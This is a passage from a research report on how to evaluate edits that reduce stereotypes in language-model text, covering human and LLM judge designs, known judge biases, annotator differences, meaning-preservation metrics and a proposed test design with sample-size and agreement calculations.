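Deciding whether an edit helped means answering four separate questions, and a rewrite can do well on one and badly on another. One edit by Lyu and colleagues, for example, turned a nurse into a construction worker, and both of their annotators gave it the top rating.

| Question | What the judge has to see | Answer for this rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Is the stereotype weaker? | Both versions, including the person's group | Yes |
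| Is the meaning the same? | Both versions | No, she has a different job |
| Is the sentence fluent? | Only the new version | Yes |
| Is the gap between groups smaller? | Many sentences about women and men | One sentence can't show this |

An annotator who rates only bias will correctly report a success, while one who rates only meaning will correctly report a failure. Whether the edit in the last row reduces bias depends on the model's other completions. If the model already wrote about more female than male construction workers, this edit would widen the gap.

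The wording of each question matters too. In an example from *Text Style Transfer Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues, 2023), a model compared "Overall, it was horrible" with "Overall, it was great" and gave the second sentence a perfect score for preserving content. The prompt had defined the top of the scale as an identical topic, which the two sentences do have. That definition makes sense for a system meant to reverse opinions, but an editor of factual text would need to ask whether the claims are the same.

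### Ways to ask about bias

The simplest design shows the judge one text and asks how biased it is. This has the advantage that the judge needn't know the text was edited, but the score depends on who gives it. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), people and an LLM judge broadly agreed on which answers were more biased, but people used a narrower range, scoring mild cases higher than the judge did and severe cases slightly lower. The same repair would therefore change those people's scores less than the judge's. Scores from different judges also can't be compared.

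A second design shows annotators the original and the rewrite together, as Lyu and colleagues did. This makes small improvements easier to notice, but annotators can guess which answer the researchers hope for, especially if they know which version was edited. Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020) argue in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?* that the framing of a question can sway people who rate machine-written text, and that researchers rarely report the wording they used. Their opinion paper is a reason for caution, but it does not measure how many annotators would wrongly answer "less biased".

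LLM judges have a similar weakness, which *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) calls refinement-aware bias. A judge scores a text differently when its input shows that the text is a refined version. In the paper's illustration, an answer scores 6 points, and its refined version scores 7 when the judge is given it alone and 8 when the judge is also given the original. These scores are illustrative, not averages from an experiment.

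Mentioning an earlier score can lower ratings instead. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts added a note that the text was a revision and gave a score for an earlier version. The researchers drew that score at random from the range below 4, so it carried no information. Seven of the eight models gave reliably lower ratings when the note was present. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. The researchers tested a warning to disregard the note in one case, and it didn't reduce the effect.

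A rewriting system that keeps revising until the score improves could easily pass such a note to its judge. A note calling the original very biased might lead the judge to rate a good repair too harshly, and one calling the new version debiased might lead it to rate that version too generously. Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't test either case, but it is safer to give the judge each version without its history.

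In a third design, the judge chooses between two rewrites, as the raters of PowerTransformer did. People often find it easier to pick the better of two sentences than to score one. But the choice doesn't show whether either sentence is acceptable. If the Asian man is on his way to a jail in one rewrite and on his way to meet an officer in the other, annotators will prefer the second, even though it still hints at a crime.

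The order of the two texts can affect the choice as well. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that early LLM judges often favoured whichever answer was in a particular position. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, deal with this by having the judge compare each pair twice, with the order swapped, and then computing

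score = ½ × (a − b)

Here a is the rating with text A first, and b is the rating with text B first. Both run from −3 to 3, and a positive number means that the first text has more of the quality being rated. If the judge gives 2 when A comes first and −1 when B comes first, both ratings favour A and the score is 1.5. If the judge favours whichever text comes first and gives 1 both times, the preference cancels out and the score is 0.

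Swapping the order doesn't remove every irrelevant preference. The 2023 study also found that judges favoured longer answers, which would give information addition an advantage over information removal regardless of how each affected the stereotype. It also found signs that models favour their own writing, so the model that edits a sentence shouldn't also judge it. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 such biases, including position, length, gender and race, and found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained highly susceptible to several of them.

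### Masking the group

Any of these designs can hide the person's group from the judges. As with the hoodie sentence, judges then can't see stereotypes that depend on the group, but if they know the group, they can apply stereotypes of their own.

The risk of revealing a person's group to an LLM judge depends on the kind of clue that reveals it. When Törnberg changed only the name in a short biography, the effects were consistent but mostly small. On average, models answered that a person was aggressive about 1 percentage point more often when the name was associated with Black people. Dialect had a far larger effect, so masking only names leaves the stronger clue in place. Models described a text as professional 77 percentage points less often when it was in African American Vernacular English than when the same content was in standard American English.

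Pauli, Barrett and colleagues checked whether gendered words were influencing their judge, GPT-4o. It had compared 19 features, such as warmth and directness, in persuasive messages that models wrote for women and for men. The researchers replaced words like "man" and "woman" with neutral ones and repeated the comparison. The two sets of results had a rank correlation of 0.99, so the judge was apparently responding to the style of the messages.

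That is reassuring for differences in style, but it doesn't carry over to a sentence about a nurse, where masking the group removes half of the stereotype. A better approach is to show the group to some judges and mask it for others. If both sets of judges prefer the sentence without "crying", the edit may only have made the sentence more cheerful. If the preference appears only when judges can see that the person is a woman, the edit has probably weakened a stereotype.

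### Who the annotators are

Two people can disagree about whether a sentence contains a stereotype. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on such disagreements, reports that annotators' moral and psychological traits correlate with the labels they give. A reader who thinks that women naturally cry more than men may see nothing to fix in the theatre sentence.

The evidence on demographic identity is mixed. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that women were slightly more likely than men to label tweets as sexist, and older people slightly more likely than younger ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. Region mattered much more. For annotators from Africa, the odds of calling a tweet sexist were 0.06 times those of the comparison group. If half of the comparison group would call a tweet sexist, only about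 6% of the African annotators would.

Even so, the content of the tweet affected the labels more than anything about the annotator. Demographic traits and unexplained error together accounted for 8% of the variation in labels. This is compatible with the large regional difference if only a few annotators came from Africa.

*Beyond Consensus* adds that identity matters less for tasks that are not socially charged, such as judging whether two words are similar. It also warns against assuming that everyone in a group labels alike, so recruiting one woman and one man doesn't ensure that a test represents women's and men's views. A test needs enough people from each group to show how much members of that group differ. It should also keep their individual labels, because a majority vote would hide disagreement that might be the most useful result.

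Even when a model replaces human judges, someone still has to decide whose view counts. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three models' labels with those of people of different genders, races and levels of education. Across the four tasks, the models didn't consistently agree more with any one group. Where a model did agree significantly more with one group than another, the probabilities of agreement were between 0.46 and 0.55, so its labels differed from those of both groups about half the time.

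### Measuring meaning automatically

Many studies of rewriting compare the words of the two versions to measure how well the meaning was preserved. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, show that this method can fail badly. They built a test of 500 rewrites in which each original sentence had two new versions. One changed the style a lot but kept the content, while the other stayed close to the original wording but contained a deliberate error.

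One task was to make the sentence "President of China lunches with Brazilian President" more positive. In the faithful version, the two presidents strengthen important ties over lunch. The faulty version, in which the Chinese president enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady, will score higher on a measure of shared words.

Three people rated how well each rewrite preserved the content, and their agreement was high (0.77, corrected for chance). The table shows how closely several automatic measures matched people's ratings on this test and on earlier collections of machine-written rewrites.

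| Measure | Correlation on earlier collections | Correlation on planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, which counts shared runs of words | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Similarity of sentence embeddings | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore, which matches words by their embeddings | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B as a judge | 0.64 | 0.82 |

The word-based measures looked adequate on the earlier collections, probably because good rewrites there stayed close to the original. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent designed their test so that closeness to the original would not indicate a good rewrite, and a language model wrote 400 of its 500 rewrites, so the figures don't describe typical text. But the four small edits closely resemble the planted errors. Replacing "nurse" with "construction worker" in "The woman worked as a nurse at a facility" keeps eight of the nine words but changes the main fact.

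LLM judges have improved on this task. In 2023, Ostheimer and colleagues found that InstructGPT, the best model they tried, was no better at judging content than METEOR, an older word-matching measure. Their correlations with human ratings were 0.40 and 0.42, respectively. For fluency, InstructGPT's correlation was 0.57, much higher than the 0.23 for a measure based on perplexity.

Llama 3 had an advantage over the other measures in the table because its prompt named the style change the rewrite was supposed to make, so it could ignore that change and look for others. This works well for politeness, where the tone can change while the request stays the same. It works less well for stereotypes, because the nurse's job is both the stereotype and the content. The judge would accept any new job if it ignored all changes to the stereotype, and would reject every new job if it counted every changed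 fact, so researchers have to decide beforehand which facts an edit may change.

Another kind of program tests for entailment, or whether one sentence must be true if the other is. Islam used both entailment and embeddings to check rewritten climate messages. One rewrite changed "As young women" to "As senior women". The embeddings of the two versions were similar, scoring 0.886 out of 1, but the entailment score was 0.002.

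Entailment checks have the opposite problem, because they flag too many edits. Islam's checks flagged between 59% and 67% of the edited messages, almost always for low entailment in at least one direction. Every deletion should fail a test that requires entailment in both directions. "The woman walks home from the theatre crying" entails "The woman walks home from the theatre", but the shorter sentence doesn't entail the longer one. When an edit removes information, the useful check is whether the original entails the rewrite.

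### How far LLM judges agree with people

Studies that use LLM judges to measure bias usually compare them with people first, and the agreement often looks good. *AccessEval* (2025), a test of disability bias, found that rank correlations with human ratings were 0.78 for DeepSeek, 0.84 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.86 for GPT-4o. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini's stereotype labels for 150 responses with those of two of its authors. The model agreed with each author nearly as well as the two authors agreed with each other. Disagreements about stereotypes came to 6%, mostly in long texts near the cut-off between biased and unbiased.

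Borderline cases matter most for small edits. A judge can easily tell a slur from a harmless sentence about the weather, and a sample full of such contrasts will produce a high correlation. It is much harder to decide whether "The Asian man drove a black BMW to meet with an officer" is better than the original. The two authors had also designed the labelling scheme, so they probably agreed with each other more than outsiders would have.

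Comparing an LLM judge with averaged human ratings can make the judge look better than it is. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), three people rated each of 198 answers, and the researchers compared an LLM judge's ratings with the average of the three. The correlations were 0.56 for how technical an answer was and 0.42 for how helpful it was, both higher than the correlations between individual people. The researchers suggest that averaging smoothed out individual quirks in the human ratings.

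Suppose each person's rating is the true value plus a random error, and any two people's ratings have a correlation of 0.50. A judge whose errors are as large as any one person's will have a correlation of 0.61 with the average of three people's ratings. The judge looks better than the people, although it is only as accurate as each of them. A fair test would compare the judge with one person at a time, or compare each person with the average of the others.

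Törnberg also objects that small samples of human labels are unlikely to reveal that a model judge treats groups differently, because a bias of a few points is hard to distinguish from ordinary errors. Finding such a bias requires repeatedly showing the judge the same text with the group changed.

### A test with separate judges

Islam's study is the most careful recent test of post-hoc rewriting. It uses short climate messages that GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 wrote for particular audiences. In 660 pairs of messages, the audiences differ only in whether they are male or female. In another 1,980 pairs, they differ only in age. These age pairs come from 330 sets of four messages, with six pairs per set. The rewriting is meant to make the two messages in a pair more alike in style.

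A different model fills each role:

1. Qwen2.5-7B rewrites one message to bring it closer to the other.
2. DeepSeek-V3.1, the selecting judge, rates from 0 to 3 how much the two messages differ in assertiveness, certainty, pressure to act and warmth. The system keeps a rewrite only if the average of these ratings falls and the wording and length stay close to the original. Otherwise the original stays.
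3. Gemma 4 31B rates the final pairs in the same way, without knowing the audience, the method or any earlier score.
4. Olmo 3.1 32B repeats the third step, as a check on Gemma.

The results include pairs whose rewrite the system rejected. Without them, the success rate of a method that edits only the easiest tenth of the texts could reflect only that tenth.

Islam first tested edits that targeted a number instead of a judge's opinion. The Persuasion Bias Index scores a message by its words:

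index = agency + certainty + 0.1 × commands

Hedges lower the certainty part. The table shows the average difference between messages for men and for women, according to the index and two of the judges.

| Messages | Gap on the index | Difference according to DeepSeek | Difference according to Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.727 | 1.047 | 0.708 |
| Word edits by rule | 0.309 | 1.162 | 0.761 |
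| All of Qwen's rewrites | 0.565 | 1.151 | 0.798 |
| Qwen's rewrites, filtered by index and wording | 0.504 | 1.082 | 0.741 |

Every method narrowed the gap on the index but made the messages less alike according to both DeepSeek and Gemma. Olmo's ratings also showed a larger difference each time, as did all three judges' ratings for the age pairs. The rule-based edits are the most similar to the lexical swaps covered in this report. They cut the targeted gap by more than half, which would rank them first in an evaluation that used only the index, but they made the judged difference about 11% larger according to DeepSeek and 7% larger according to Gemma.

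The index doesn't include warmth, which may explain part of the conflict. Messages for women contained more warm words than messages for men, and edits made to improve the index score would not have corrected that.

Rewrites that had to satisfy the selecting judge did better, but only slightly. Islam compared several rules for choosing which message to edit. These are the changes in Gemma's average rating, including unedited pairs:

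| What the system edits | Gender pairs edited | Change, gender | Age pairs edited | Change, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the message with the lower index | 21% | −0.009 | 23% | −0.018 |
| Whichever single message gives the better result | 37% | −0.022 | 39% | −0.026 |
| Both messages | 18% | −0.027 | 16% | −0.030 |

The changes are on a scale from 0 to 3, and the first one could be due to chance. Choosing the better single edit reduced the difference between messages for men and women by about 3%. It made 61 of the 660 pairs more alike and 24 less alike, and left the other 575 with the same rating. More than half of its advantage over the first rule came from editing more pairs. Islam says that such effects are detectable but may have no practical benefit.

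Some apparent successes were also mistakes. One message began by addressing "a young woman", and its partner addressed a senior. After the system edited both, the young woman's message read "As a wise senior, you've seen changes." Gemma correctly rated the pair a full point more alike overall, since both messages now addressed a senior. The rating couldn't reflect that one of them had the wrong audience, because the design hid the intended audience from Gemma to keep its ratings impartial.

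The judges often disagreed about individual pairs. Gemma and Olmo gave the same rating for certainty only 25% of the time, and Olmo's average was 0.78 points higher, many times the size of any improvement in the table. They mostly agreed on the direction of the changes, because a judge whose ratings are always too severe makes the same error before and after an edit. When Gemma rated identical pairs twice, all its ratings matched in 98% of the gender pairs, which shows that its ratings are repeatable but not that they are right.

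One person rated 160 of the pairs without knowing which method had produced them. The rank correlations between this person's ratings and those of DeepSeek and Gemma were only 0.21 to 0.35. The models may have responded to differences that people don't notice, or the person may have been inconsistent. Eight pairs appeared twice, and the person repeated the earlier rating only 54% of the time. With a single annotator, it is impossible to tell these explanations apart, and Islam bases no main conclusion on these ratings.

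### A test of the four edits

Lyu and colleagues' 49 sentences tested only one kind of replacement. A test of all four edits could work as follows.

1. Collect completions that several readers, not a word list, consider stereotyped, about race as well as gender, and draw 385 at random.
2. Apply each of the four edits to every sentence. If an edit is impossible, such as an antonym for "babysitter", keep the original and count it as no improvement.
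3. Add about 140 control pairs. In half of them, the two versions are identical. In the other half, they differ in a harmless way, such as "a small town" and "a little town".
4. Show the two versions in random order, labelled A and B, without mentioning that anyone has edited either. Ask which relies more on a stereotype, and allow "no difference" as an answer.
5. Show the group to three annotators and mask it, including any pronouns, for three others.
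6. Have different people judge meaning and fluency, so that a pleasant sentence doesn't earn a better rating for accuracy.

The number 385 comes from the usual formula for estimating a share:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

Here p is the true share of sentences that improve, m is the margin of error, and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. The researchers don't know p in advance, so they use 0.5, which requires the largest sample. With a margin of 0.05, n is 384.2, which rounds up to 385.

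The 385 sentences must all be different. Six opinions on one sentence make the verdict on that sentence more reliable but provide no information about other sentences. Kapetanovic and colleagues collected 185,271 valid ratings but based their margins of error on the 20 texts the models had rated.

If annotators prefer the supposedly edited version in 55% of the real pairs and 15% of the controls, the edit accounts for roughly 40 percentage points. About 140 controls are enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 10% to within five points. Controls with harmless changes are needed mainly for LLM judges, which can recognize identical texts and call them a tie. Van Koevering and Field used a similar comparison when they mixed 20 real requests with 54 that GPT-4 had rewritten. People rated the rewritten requests 3.84 out of 5 for realism and the real ones 4.37, so the rewritten requests scored about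 half a point below real ones, though they were more than a point below the maximum.

The test should report agreement as well as averages. For two annotators, a common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each mark 22 of 49 sentences as clearly improved. The average is 22 whichever sentences they mark, but κ depends on how much they agree. By chance alone, they would agree on about 51% of the sentences. If they agree on 70%, κ is 0.39. If they mark the same 22, κ is 1, and if they have only four marked sentences in common, it is −0.48.

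The stereotype question requires 10,080 ratings, six for each of the 1,540 edited pairs and 140 controls, or about 100 people rating 100 pairs each. The annotators should answer questions about their own background and views only after they finish rating, so that the questions don't reveal the purpose. An LLM judge could rate the same pairs in both orders at little cost, and comparing its ratings with the human ones would show whether it could replace people in a larger test.

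Even this sample can't distinguish between edits that perform almost equally well. The margin of error for the difference between two shares near 50% is about seven percentage points, although using the same sentences for every edit may reduce it. Measuring the gap between groups requires a separate sample of several hundred unselected completions about women and as many about men. Researchers would edit only the sentences that an editor would normally flag, return them to the sample, and compare the total variation distance between the groups before and after editing.
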